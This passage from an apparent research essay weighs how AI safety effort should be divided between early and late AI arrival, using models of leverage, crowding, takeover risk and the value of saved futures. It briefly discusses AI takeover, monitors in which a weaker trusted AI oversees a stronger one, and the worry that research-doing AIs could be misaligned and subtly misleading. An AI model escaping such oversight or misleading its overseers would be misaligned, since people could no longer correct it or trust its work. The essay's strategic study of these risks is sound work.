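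Someone in Demski's position can hardly use the threshold to choose between projects of similar value, because the answer would change from week to week. A slow project with a tenfold advantage would still meet the threshold after either conversation, unless the chance of early arrival was very high.

Slow projects now get some funding, contrary to the claim that they get none. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for human self-enhancement is close to the first project on Benson-Tilsen's list. Coefficient Giving has been helping people found organisations despite its short timelines. Much of the field's staff also does work that takes a long time to produce results. Ord's last step, which infers what the field lacks from what one person should do, is therefore the weakest in his argument. It is more convincing for particular kinds of slow work than for slow work in general.

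### Why few workers are not enough

Under the logarithmic rule, if one subject has ten people and another has a thousand, the next researcher does a hundred times as much good in the small one, provided that the subjects are equally important and equally tractable (doubling the effort achieves as much in one as in the other). If doubling the effort achieved only 1/200 as much in the small subject, the next researcher would do twice as much good in the large one.

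A low headcount, such as the eight people the staff list shows in agent foundations, has two possible explanations. Funders may have overlooked the subject because its results would come late, or researchers may have tried it and been unable to make progress. AI governance was equally obscure when Ord first heard of it, and it turned out to be tractable, but people know that only because some of them spent years finding out.

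The logarithmic rule is also unreliable when very few people work on a problem. It implies that the first few people achieve the most, but one diplomat working alone on an international treaty may achieve nothing. Such projects need a minimum number of people, so funding the first few is wasted if nobody will fund the rest.

Ord's best argument for a specific slow project concerns the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Wiblin remarked that this work felt sidelined, and that it would feel a little irrelevant if AI began improving itself rapidly next year. Ord replied that governments may one day want a treaty to delay superintelligence. If Bengio's team has a credible safe method by then, governments can delay and still expect to get the benefits later. Without one, they may think they must choose between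 taking the risk and never having the benefits, and decide against the delay.

This gives the project a definite use if AI comes late, which a low headcount can't do. It doesn't show that the method will work. Ord thinks the team might have to abandon its initial approach and try another, which is a reason to start early.

He also suggested that somebody catalogue the things we would wish people had spent time building if we learned that we had 10 or 15 years. Wiblin's candidate was an organisation to work out what to do when there is no work left for people, including how governments should respond. He knew of none with that mission and thought one would need years to become credible. An entry like that would need an estimate of what the organisation could change, as well as the observation that nobody has founded it.

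## In which worlds effort changes more

In the worked example, if the probability of early arrival was 0.3, an 80% share for short-timeline worlds was right only if effort did 9.3 times as much good there as elsewhere. If the probability was 0.6, effort had to do 2.7 times as much good. People who defend the field's tilt towards these worlds believe that effort does do much more good there. Some of their reasons concern leverage and others concern neglectedness, which the formula already counts separately.

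### Clearer sight and fewer people

Cotton-Barratt gave a reason of each kind in his 2015 report. The first is about leverage. He called it nearsightedness, meaning that we have a better idea of what will help if AI comes soon. Someone preparing for AI that is three years away can study systems much like today's, but if it is 20 years away, they have to guess what it will be built from and who will build it.

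His other reason was diminishing returns. The later AI arrives, the more work people will have done on making it safe, and the less one more year of work will add. Preparing for an early arrival is more neglected because only people working now can do it. This neglectedness accounted for most of early arrival's advantage in his model. His colleagues' median guesses gave early arrival an advantage of 1.5 for nearsightedness and 10 for the difference in total effort.

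Those guesses are 11 years old, but the model is easy to update. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other guesses still hold, extra work on early arrival is 15 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival. The factor of 10 is the hardest guess to justify keeping, because it shrinks whenever the argument persuades someone to move to early-arrival work.

His second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, can now give the opposite answer, because the comparison depends on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has received so far. In 2015 the median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one. If 80% of past work has by now gone to early arrival, and early and late arrival are equally likely, extra work on late arrival is four times as valuable. So the same probabilities can favour early arrival by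 15 to 1 or late arrival by 4 to 1, depending on whether work done now mostly helps directly or mostly brings in other people.

Cotton-Barratt drew a more cautious conclusion from his own numbers, that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

### How crowded a later world would be

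Others have put the difference in total effort much higher. In September 2022, a researcher posted a follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, which had argued for doing safety work in universities. The follow-up suggested that worlds where AI arrives early might be hopeless and therefore a poor target. A commenter replied that if the community kept growing at its current pace, a world with 20 years to prepare might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with five. Extra work would then matter about 1,000 times as much in the five-year world.

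The figure depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At a steady annual rate g, total work over n years is proportional to (1 + g)ⁿ − 1, which gives these ratios:

| Annual growth in effort | Total over 20 years, relative to total over five |
|---|---|
| 57% | about 1,000 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 25% | 42 |
| 10% | 9 |

The staff list behind *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* implies growth of about 40% a year, but it covers only three years. MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism at 10–25% a year. The commenter did not rely on the 1,000 either, and guessed that, all things considered, the value of work falls about tenfold for each decade of delay. Another commenter's best guess was three- to fivefold. Over the 15 years between the two worlds, the first guess gives an advantage of about 32 times and the second gives 5 to 11 times.

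With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work on late arrival depends on the average of 1/x, where x is the total effort, so the average size of the field can mislead. An answer to the LessWrong question *how much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* supposes a 50% chance that 10,000 times as many people will work on alignment, and a 50% chance that the field will stay about as small as it is now. Extra work keeps its full value in half of these futures, so the overall discount is only about 50%. The average size, about 5,000 times today's, would wrongly suggest that present work on late arrival is almost worthless.

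Cotton-Barratt had made the same correction in his formula. The answer omits the fact that a field of constant size still does four times as much work in 20 years as in five. Allowing for that, extra work in the five-year world is about eight times as valuable. That is a large advantage, but far less than 1,000 times, and anyone who thinks the world may go on ignoring the problem has to accept a similar limit on the advantage.

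The size of the advantage matters because differences in difficulty could cancel a small one. The 2022 commenter thought that only an overconfident view of how hard alignment is could outweigh the effect of crowding. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* lends this some support by estimating that tractability varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000 across the problems people usually analyse. Most differences within that range would not cancel a thousandfold advantage, but they might cancel an eightfold one.

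### Whether greater risk means greater leverage

Greenblatt, in his reply to Ord's Forethought essay, accepted the argument from neglectedness and added three reasons of his own for thinking that effort counts for more in short-timeline worlds:

- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, so people can aim their work more accurately.
- Short timelines are riskier, and he thinks most interventions do more in riskier worlds.
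- People find it easier to think concretely about events that are close, which he expects to protect them from some biases.

The first is Cotton-Barratt's nearsightedness, which also has a political side. In 2020, Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong "what considerations influence whether I have more influence" over short or long timelines. One answer was that if AI comes soon, we have a good idea which projects will build it, and some people in the field already work on them. If it comes later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it, and the field would have much less influence over either.

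Greenblatt offers little evidence for the third reason, which he describes as mostly psychological. Hobbhahn's complaint that nobody had published a detailed plan for AGI by 2027 counts somewhat against it, because even if a near date makes concrete thinking easier, people may not do it.

His second reason is the most important and the most disputed. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney, who commented on a draft of MacAskill and Taylor's note, gives a version of it that applies to people who think the overall risk is low. He points out that for them, much of the risk probably lies in worlds where AI arrives unusually early. The fifth of futures in which AI arrives earliest might contain half of the catastrophes.

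If the overall risk of catastrophe is 4%, the earliest fifth of futures accounts for half of it if the risk is 10% in those futures and 2.5% in the rest. But if the overall risk is 50%, half of it is 25 percentage points, and the earliest fifth would contribute only 20 even if every future in it ended in catastrophe. Anyone who puts the overall risk above 40% must therefore place more than half of it in later futures.

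Delaney also gives the opposite argument, which applies to people who think catastrophe is very likely. On their view, if we survive, it will probably be because AI came late and gave us time, so effort should go to the worlds where success is possible. For this reason, Benson-Tilsen recommended work that would help in 20 or 50 years.

A common model of success reconciles the two arguments. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the extra effort, and suppose that each doubling of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The gain from a little more effort is then proportional to P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50% and falls towards zero as success becomes either certain or hopeless. The pairs of chances in this table are illustrations:

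| Chance of success, early worlds | Chance of success, later worlds | Leverage in early worlds, from risk alone (later worlds = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.08 |

Early worlds are riskier in every row of the table, but the extra risk raises leverage only in the first. Greenblatt acknowledges that his claim is sensitive to his views on the level of risk, and the table shows how sensitive it is. Two people can agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still draw opposite conclusions about where to work, because one thinks the danger can still be reduced and the other thinks reducing it is nearly hopeless.

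A moderate pessimist can still have reason to favour early worlds because they are less crowded. If later worlds will receive ten times as much total work, the third row favours early work by 3.6 to 1, though the last row still slightly favours later worlds.

### Two ways to improve the future

In all of these arguments, preventing catastrophe counts as equally valuable whenever it happens. MacAskill and Taylor dispute that in their Forethought note, arguing that before we choose which worlds to save from an AI takeover, we should ask how good each would be once saved.

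They compare three dates for the full automation of AI R&D. If it happens by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very probably be responsible, and the world will look much as it does now. Governments and most industries will have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement will exist. Software improvements will probably increase AI systems' abilities quickly. The AI safety field will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but it won't have time to spend most of the money well.

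If automation comes by the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, though China might, and today's leading companies may have fallen behind other companies or a government project. AI at least as capable as today's will have had about a decade to spread through the economy. That decade might bring better reasoning tools and defences against disease, but also more propaganda and a greater danger of engineered pandemics. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The expected takeoff is slowest in this scenario, so people may have human-level AI workers for some time before superintelligence appears.

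The note then separates two ways to help. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Examples of work with trajectory impact include preventing a coup carried out with AI and improving how a society reasons about its problems.

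The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, prints the formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if we do, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its benefit for a given timeline is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

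The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Suppose P is 0.7 and K is 0.2. A project that lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. A project that doesn't change that risk but raises K from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. The first project would do twice as much good in a world where K was 0.4.

### What a saved future would be worth

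To compare K across the three dates, the authors assume that nearly all of the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, and that four kinds of failure would rule these out over roughly the next century:

- Fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few of those with power start with values good enough to lead somewhere good after careful reflection.
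- That reflection goes wrong, or people with different values fail to reach the bargains that would satisfy most of them.

Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that civilisation had avoided an AI takeover and the failures above it in the list. K is the product of the four chances. In the table, the "printed" row is from the note and the last row is the product of the figures above it.

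| Chance of avoiding | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Lack of good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failed reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
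| **K, printed** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **K, recalculated** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, so the printed 0.14 is too low. MacAskill's printed 0.043 should be 0.042. According to the note, work aimed at 2045 has to reduce takeover risk by 58–93% more than work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice. Correcting the products narrows that range to 62–75% and doesn't change the order of the three dates for either author.

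The comparison between 2027 and 2035 matters more for the dispute. A saved future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario by Taylor's printed multipliers (0.27 / 0.21) and 54% more by MacAskill's (0.068 / 0.044). Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if the same effort would lower the risk in that scenario by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. These thresholds assume the two scenarios are equally likely. If 2035 were twice as likely, they would double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

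MacAskill rates any saved future much lower than Taylor does, mainly because he is far stricter about which values are good enough. This doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on each author's own ratios.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows for good-enough values and for reflection and bargaining. Taylor calls her figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about his figures for reflection and bargaining. If each had given 2027 the same figures as 2035 in those two rows, the advantage would fall from 29% to about 4% for Taylor and from 54% to about 6% for MacAskill.

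The authors also warn that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put the short timelines first. They began by expecting longer timelines to produce better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic, but the exercise made them much less sure. They think the lasting result is the general point that K belongs in the calculation. Their table shows only that K might plausibly vary by half between dates, a small difference compared with the disagreements over crowding and risk.

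### China and the concentration of power

MacAskill and Taylor rank 2035 above both the earlier and the later date because they worry most about a few people in the United States taking control if AI arrives very soon, and more about authoritarian governments, especially China's, if it arrives late.

Taylor's notes contain enough numbers to recalculate the top row of her table. She estimates the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. She then estimates the risk of a coup for the United States, and puts the risk of extreme concentration for China at about 50% whatever the date.

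| Taylor's estimates | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup risk if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration by way of the US | 19% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Extreme concentration by way of China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Total risk | 24% | 20.5% | 27% |

The American risk falls quickly because a slower takeoff gives institutions time to notice a coup and prepare for it. The Chinese risk rises steadily, and the total is lowest in the middle. (The 2045 column implies a 73% chance of avoiding concentration, where Taylor's main table has 75%. With 73%, K would be about 0.15, so this does not explain the printed 0.14 either.)

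When the note appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that it hardly explained why the United States would lose its lead. The note does give some reasons: China may learn to make advanced chips at home, it may be better at expanding industrial production quickly, and a later takeoff would depend more on building chips and less on improving software. These are reasons for uncertainty about who will lead in 2045, but they don't justify a figure as exact as 50%.

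The ranking holds even if that figure changes a lot. If China's chance of a decisive advantage stayed at 10% in 2045 and the American chance were 75%, the top row of Taylor's table would rise from 75% to about 90%, and K would rise from 0.157 to 0.19, still well below the 0.27 for 2035. China also affects the lower rows. MacAskill thinks a Chinese lead makes it much more likely that power falls to a small group, even one of more than 20 people, and a small group is less likely to include anyone with good values. But he also credits Taylor with the idea that a state that controls information might protect people from AI-made propaganda so persuasive that a free society couldn't recover from it.

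Other catastrophes hardly affect the result. The annual risk of war and engineered disease may be unusually high in the years before superintelligence, so a later arrival means more dangerous years. But both authors put the chance of avoiding such catastrophes at 95% or more for every arrival date.

### Different advice for different people

The Forethought note gives separate advice to three groups. For people who already know the field well and can work on takeover risk immediately, it favours focusing on early dates. According to the note, such people can plausibly reduce the risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 world, which is enough to make up for the lower value of the future there. The note doesn't estimate the reduction itself, so this conclusion rests on general arguments about influence and neglectedness, namely that researchers have close ties to the companies now in the lead and that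 fewer people are competing for those companies' attention.

The paper recommends that funders focus on worlds where AI arrives closer to 2035. If AI comes very soon, the field will lack people more than money, and it would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028. With more time, funders can start organisations and large projects and let them grow. They may also be able to pay for AI workers. Hiring a thousand good researchers takes years, but once an AI system can do a job under proper control, a funder could run as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows.

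Coefficient Giving's trouble in finding enough grantmakers is consistent with this argument. If the argument is right, early arrival deserves a smaller share of the field's money than of its people's time. A single percentage for the whole field would hide that difference. If 80% of both went to early arrival, for example, that might be about the right share of staff time but far too much of the money.

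The note's advice is the opposite for people who work on improving the future after humanity avoids takeover. It tentatively suggests they focus on dates such as 2045, because a takeover would waste their work and the authors think one is less likely in later worlds. By then, more people will have worked on the problem and researchers will know more. A slower takeoff also makes the main safeguards more effective. Many of them use a weaker, trusted AI system to watch or train a stronger one, and they could fail if abilities jumped too far at once.

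This argument is stronger for people who are pessimistic about avoiding takeover. If the chance of avoiding it is 40% in early worlds and 70% in later ones, the same improvement to the future is worth 75% more in the later worlds. If the chances are 90% and 95%, it is worth only about 6% more. The paper leaves open whether people could improve the future by more or by less if AI arrives later. Researchers would understand the problems better, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI. For someone optimistic about avoiding takeover, a modest loss of influence would cancel the 6% advantage.

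The link between late arrival and a slow takeoff is also disputed. In the older LessWrong discussion, one participant thought a later takeoff was more likely to be fast, because the world will have many more chips by then and a single new insight could take effect on a huge scale almost at once. If that is right, later worlds lose much of their safety advantage, and the case for aiming trajectory work at them becomes weak. MacAskill and Taylor, however, argue that whatever makes each step in AI harder would both delay AI's arrival and slow the takeoff. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

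They also see one way early arrival might be safer. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so gain a good understanding of human values, which may make them easier to train to behave well. A later system built on other principles might lack that understanding. By contrast, a participant in the 2020 discussion considered today's general approach hard to make safe. The authors still conclude that the overall risk is probably lower if AI comes later.

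The advice fits less well now than it did in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. That date is now about 13 months away. The paper described takeover work as having the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work at the shorter end. A timeline with full automation at the end of 2027 is now shorter than that range. People who could start immediately in January now have only a little over half the time left, and anyone who needs a year of training no longer has time to help in that world.

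### Where Greenblatt parts company

Greenblatt and the Forethought note both argue that skilled people working directly on takeover risk should mostly prepare for early arrival, partly because of neglectedness and the higher risk of takeover. Greenblatt extends this to most people in the field, or at least to most of its labour weighted by quality. He also expects work for early arrival to carry over fairly well to later worlds.

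He disagrees with the note about trajectory work, which he calls work on "better futures". He is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a high fraction of the field's work should be on better futures, and that this work has more leverage when timelines are longer. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both.

MacAskill's table shows why someone might accept the first part. With K at 0.068, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.00068. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 0.7, raising K by one point adds 0.007, about ten times as much. With Taylor's K of 0.27, the advantage is less than threefold. Raising K by a point may be much harder than cutting takeover risk by a point, so these figures don't settle how the field should divide its work. But anyone who thinks that even a future without takeover will probably fall far short of its potential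 has a reason to do more trajectory work and, by the note's reasoning, to give more weight to later dates. The right mix of arrival dates therefore depends partly on what the field is trying to achieve.

A forum post turns Greenblatt's views into an explicit division. It starts from when the most important decisions about AI will be made, since many of them could come years after a milestone such as automated research. It reports that Greenblatt endorsed something like the second column of this table. The writer then counts effort before 2029 at three times its normal value and effort after 2036 at a third.

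| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The writer was not sure that the field's actual division differed much from the last column. If the two were close, the charge of overconcentration would be mostly wrong. But the multipliers are crude, and the writer says they may be totally wrong. They come from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. Applying them raises the share of important decisions that fall before 2033 from 40% to 68%.

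The multipliers also include neglectedness, which is appropriate when one person is deciding where to help next (the post's main purpose) but not when dividing a whole budget.

### How much of the tilt leverage can justify

For takeover work, a rough estimate of leverage alone is Cotton-Barratt's 1.5 for nearsightedness, multiplied by the effect of danger from the table of risks and divided by 1.29 to 1.54. The divisor is how many times as much a saved future is worth in 2035 as in 2027. Early work has 2.6 to 3.1 times the leverage of later work for someone who puts the chance of success at 60% in early worlds and 90% in later ones, but only about 0.35 to 0.42 times for someone who puts the chances at 10% and 50%.

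| View of the chance of success | Leverage of early worlds | Best early share if early arrival has probability 0.3 | Best early share at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% early, 90% later | about 3 | 56% | 82% |
| 10% early, 50% later | about 0.4 | 15% | 38% |

Leverage alone puts the best share near 80% only for someone who is optimistic about success and expects AI early. The inputs are guesses from different years, and the dates they compare don't match exactly, so the table can't determine the best share to within ten percentage points. But it shows that plausible differences in leverage fall well short of the factor of 9.3 needed to justify an 80% share when the probability of early arrival is 0.3. Anyone who thinks early arrival is that unlikely and still defends such a share has to rely on crowding, which means believing that people in the 2030s will do the work for later arrival that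 the field leaves undone today.

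## Whether work for later arrival can wait

A commenter on Delaney's Effective Altruism Forum post gave a simple argument for leaving this work to people in the 2030s. If AI comes late, little is lost by doing the slow work later, but if it comes soon, only work done now can help. The commenter concluded that the field should do the urgent work first and the slow work afterwards, if there is still time.

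Delaney makes a related point about option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. If AI arrives later than people prepared for, they still have time to make a new plan, but they don't if it arrives earlier. After weighing this with the other arguments, Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, that is early 2029.

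If postponing work for later arrival did no harm, even a 10% chance of early arrival would be a good enough reason to put the urgent work first. But postponing it is harmless only if the field notices in time that AI is late, can then move its people and money, and loses little by starting slow work late.

### Noticing that AI is late

If AI is going to arrive in 2040, the field won't know that in 2030. It will know only that AI hasn't arrived yet, which may barely change the forecast. Suppose AI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, however many years have already passed. The median arrival date is then always about five years away. A field that waits for the median to move further away will never start its slow work, even though AI takes more than 15 years to arrive in about one in eight futures.

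Real forecasts have longer tails, so each year without AI pushes the expected date back, but slowly. On the curve in Ord's Forethought essay, there is a 72% chance that AI has not arrived by January 2029. If it hasn't, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is about half. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2033, the chance for the following four years is about a third. Someone who accepted that curve in early 2026 and waited for odds that low before starting a ten-year project would wait seven years and finish in 2043 instead of 2036.

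Forecasters also revise their timelines in both directions. A field that followed Lifland's median would have turned towards slow work in late 2025 and away from it a year later. Funders could protect themselves against such reversals by deciding now, for example, that a fixed share of their money will go to slow projects if nobody has fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2029, whatever the forecasts are by then.

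### Moving people and money

Many grants last only two or three years, which should make money easy to move, but the budget for postponed work could shrink in the worlds where that work is needed. The field's wealth comes partly from investments in AI companies, and MacAskill and Taylor warn in a Forethought note that longer timelines raise the chance of an AI winter, in which progress stalls and valuations crash. A funder who wants to postpone slow work therefore has a reason to hold some assets that would keep their value through an AI winter.

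The people needed to do the later work may also be gone. MacAskill and Taylor mention that over long periods a movement can fizzle out or drift from its original values. They think planners can allow for this by assuming a lower growth rate, which works for estimating an average but helps little if the movement has actually collapsed.

Delaney is more hopeful about people. Many in the field are early in their careers and will be more senior if AI comes late. Some of that seniority will come whatever they work on now. Three years of work on safeguards at an AI company may well make a researcher a better candidate to run an institute in 2030, but it won't move them up the ranks of a civil service.

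### What a late start costs

Some kinds of work are more valuable when done later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that people are nearsighted about distant dangers, so early research may address the wrong part of a danger or a problem that others would have solved anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

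He thought work that finds a better direction, builds lasting skills or attracts more people was better done early. An hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of later work. He also gave serial depth as a reason to start early, since some work has stages that must be finished in order. He was least sure how much this mattered, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

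Ord's distinction supports postponing most studies of the particular AI systems or companies of 2040, a large class of work for later arrival, because nobody knows what those systems or companies will be. Work that compounds should not wait, because a delay shrinks the eventual result. A community that grows by 20% a year is about 15 times as large after 15 years, but only about 6 times as large if its growth starts five years late. The 20% is illustrative, though it lies within the 10–25% that MacAskill and Taylor report for effective altruism.

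| Annual growth | Size after 15 years (now = 1) | Size if growth starts five years late | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 62% |
| 20% | 15.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 25% | 28.4 | 9.3 | 33% |

A project whose benefits don't compound loses much less than the 60% in the middle row. If it does the same amount of good every year, a five-year delay leaves it ten years out of 15, so it loses a third of the good it would have done. A two-year study that nobody needs before 2041 loses nothing from the same delay.

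The table probably exaggerates the loss for the AI safety field. Urgent projects also recruit people, so the field would keep growing while it concentrated on early arrival. A community that starts late could also catch up by growing at 31% a year for ten years, which is slower than the field's recent growth of about 40%. But Ord warned that very fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

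He also expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest. Suppose a community can't grow beyond five times its present size. At 20% a year, it reaches that limit in about nine years, or 14 if it starts five years late. By year 15 the delay makes no difference to its size, although it has had fewer people in the meantime.

Extra money helps less with work that must happen in sequence. Delaney gives some international agreements as an example. MacAskill and Taylor expect a strong AI safety community in China to take a long time to build, and it would matter more on longer timelines, when China is more likely to lead. They also give the example of junior politicians, who have to win one office before they can stand for the next, so a funder who starts five years late cannot speed up their careers by doubling the budget.

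Postponement can still be justified when the average project loses much of its value by starting late. In the illustrative case, an 80% share for short-timeline worlds was right if later work would be worth 0.73 times today's budget and could fully replace work done now. If starting late loses 60% of the value, the later work has to be worth about 1.8 times today's budget for that share to be right. A field that keeps growing into the 2030s would easily spend that much. Postponement is not justified for projects that no later spending can replace. The case for it is also much weaker if the field postpones its own growth, because that growth was supposed to provide the later budget.

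### A degree now or later

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) considers the same trade-off for a single person who could either take a master's in public policy in 2027 and 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful through 2036 and have no effect after that.

With a single arrival date at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree are worth exactly as much as five years at 1.4 times the value with it. The post then replaces the single date with the division of important decisions that Greenblatt endorsed, and later gives extra weight to early decisions. The first two rows below follow from the post's assumptions. The last row adds the option of postponing the degree, and assumes that the decisions of 2029–2032 are spread evenly over those years.

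| Plan | Score on share of decisions alone | Score with extra weight on early decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60 | 87 |
| Degree in 2027–28 | 63 | 60 |
| Work first, degree in 2029–30 | 61 | 87 |

Before the extra weight is applied, all three plans are nearly equal. Afterwards, studying first is clearly the worst, and postponing the degree does as well as skipping it. Anyone who plans to study later can also drop the plan in 2029 if AI looks close. The commenter's argument works for this person because the degree adds a fixed 40% and a university will still offer it in two years. Neither condition holds for a movement whose growth depends on its present size.

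In a 2014 essay, Ord advised putting more effort into growth and choosing a direction over the following decade, with more specific research after that. When the Effective Altruism Forum brought the essay back in January 2026, Mjreard argued in a comment that the community should have put more into growth and less into research, because it still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems.

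### Handing unfinished research to AI

The commenter's argument assumes that slow work is useless if AI comes early. Vladimir Nesov disputed this in April 2025, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Nesov argued that if AIs become capable researchers before humans have finished a line of research, people can ask the AIs to finish it, but only if somebody has made the subject clear enough to describe. Otherwise people have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study.

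Nesov's main example was agent foundations, which human researchers might need decades to turn into practical methods. The argument matters less for control or the interpretability of language models, which could have practical uses soon without a hand-off.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that people who expect to hand their research off to AI should choose their work differently from people who expect to finish it themselves. He argued that an AI company's leaders would have to approve of the research before their AI systems spent time on it, so researchers need credibility and a widely accepted account of why the work would help. He said they should also put themselves in a position to supervise AI systems doing research, and leave engineering-heavy projects until AI has made engineering easy.

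John Wentworth doubted that company leaders would matter much, because outsiders can buy access to models close to the best ones and direct the research themselves. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the computing power and would use more of it for their own research once that research was automated. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if they became too dangerous or too profitable to share. If progress sped up enough, a public model 90 days older than the best private one could be as far behind it as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

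If Teixeira and Ruthenis are right, many unfinished theories will have no AI researcher to finish them in time, and the theorists would do better to win support inside the companies now. Nesov's argument does not require every theory to be taken up, but a theorist with no prospect of access can't count on an unfinished theory being worth much.

Charbel-Raphaël accepted that an unfinished theory is better than nothing, but thought short timelines still made such research about a tenth as useful. Researchers who spend time on it can't spend that time on present systems or policy. A flawed theory could also send AI researchers in the wrong direction, and theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work remains relevant.

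The earlier calculation assumed that a late project is worthless and that work done now is worth 1.5 times as much as later work. On those assumptions, a slow project with a 65% chance of being late had to be 4.3 times as valuable as the quick option to be worth choosing. If a late project keeps a tenth of its value, that figure falls to 3.6, and if it keeps half, to 2.2. So Nesov's argument could change many decisions, but only if Charbel-Raphaël's estimate is much too low.

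Another commenter, Haiku, rejected the idea because the AIs doing the research would be misaligned and couldn't be trusted with it. This is a serious problem for conceptual research, where a subtly wrong argument can look convincing. It matters less for mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof even if the system that wrote it can't be trusted, though the proof may still address the wrong question.

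### What AI's research record changes

A discussion from March 2026, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, gave little reason to expect an early hand-off of research to AIs. One researcher found that AI coding tools could run simple experiments well but had mediocre taste, and were otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus".

AI has become much better at mathematics since then. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic describes colleagues who are distressed that amateurs can get a career-defining theorem by asking an AI. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic imagines a single doctoral student using AI to produce hundreds or thousands of theorems, too many for each to deserve its own paper.

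For proofs, this record strengthens the case for waiting. If an AI can prove a theorem in 2027 from a short request, a human who spends 2026 on the same proof has added little. But these requests are usually for problems that mathematicians have already stated precisely, often with a large literature around them, so AI's success depends partly on earlier human work. In a more direct case, volunteers planned a formal proof and wrote much of the code for it, and the company Math Inc. then used its AI agent Gauss to finish it.

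Agent foundations has few problems in that condition. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the subject, argues that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. A theorem about agents can be valid mathematics even if its axioms describe nothing real, but it is useful for safety only if its definitions fit the systems people are worried about. AI could therefore prove many theorems from a bad definition of a goal without making anyone safer.

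So a theorist who expects AI soon should spend less time on proofs and more on working out which definitions are right and how people could recognise a good answer. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* similarly concluded that people most need a way to verify an approach before they hand it over, and some idea of whether it will work. This advice could go out of date. The complaint about mediocre taste is nine months old, and if AI becomes good at choosing definitions too, that work can also wait.

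### Slow research that could help early

Nesov's argument applies to research that takes humans a long time but would be useful as soon as somebody finished it. A complete theory of goal-directed systems would help in 2028 if AI could produce it by then. Counting all such research as work for later arrival would overstate the field's preparation for the 2040s and understate its preparation for 2028.

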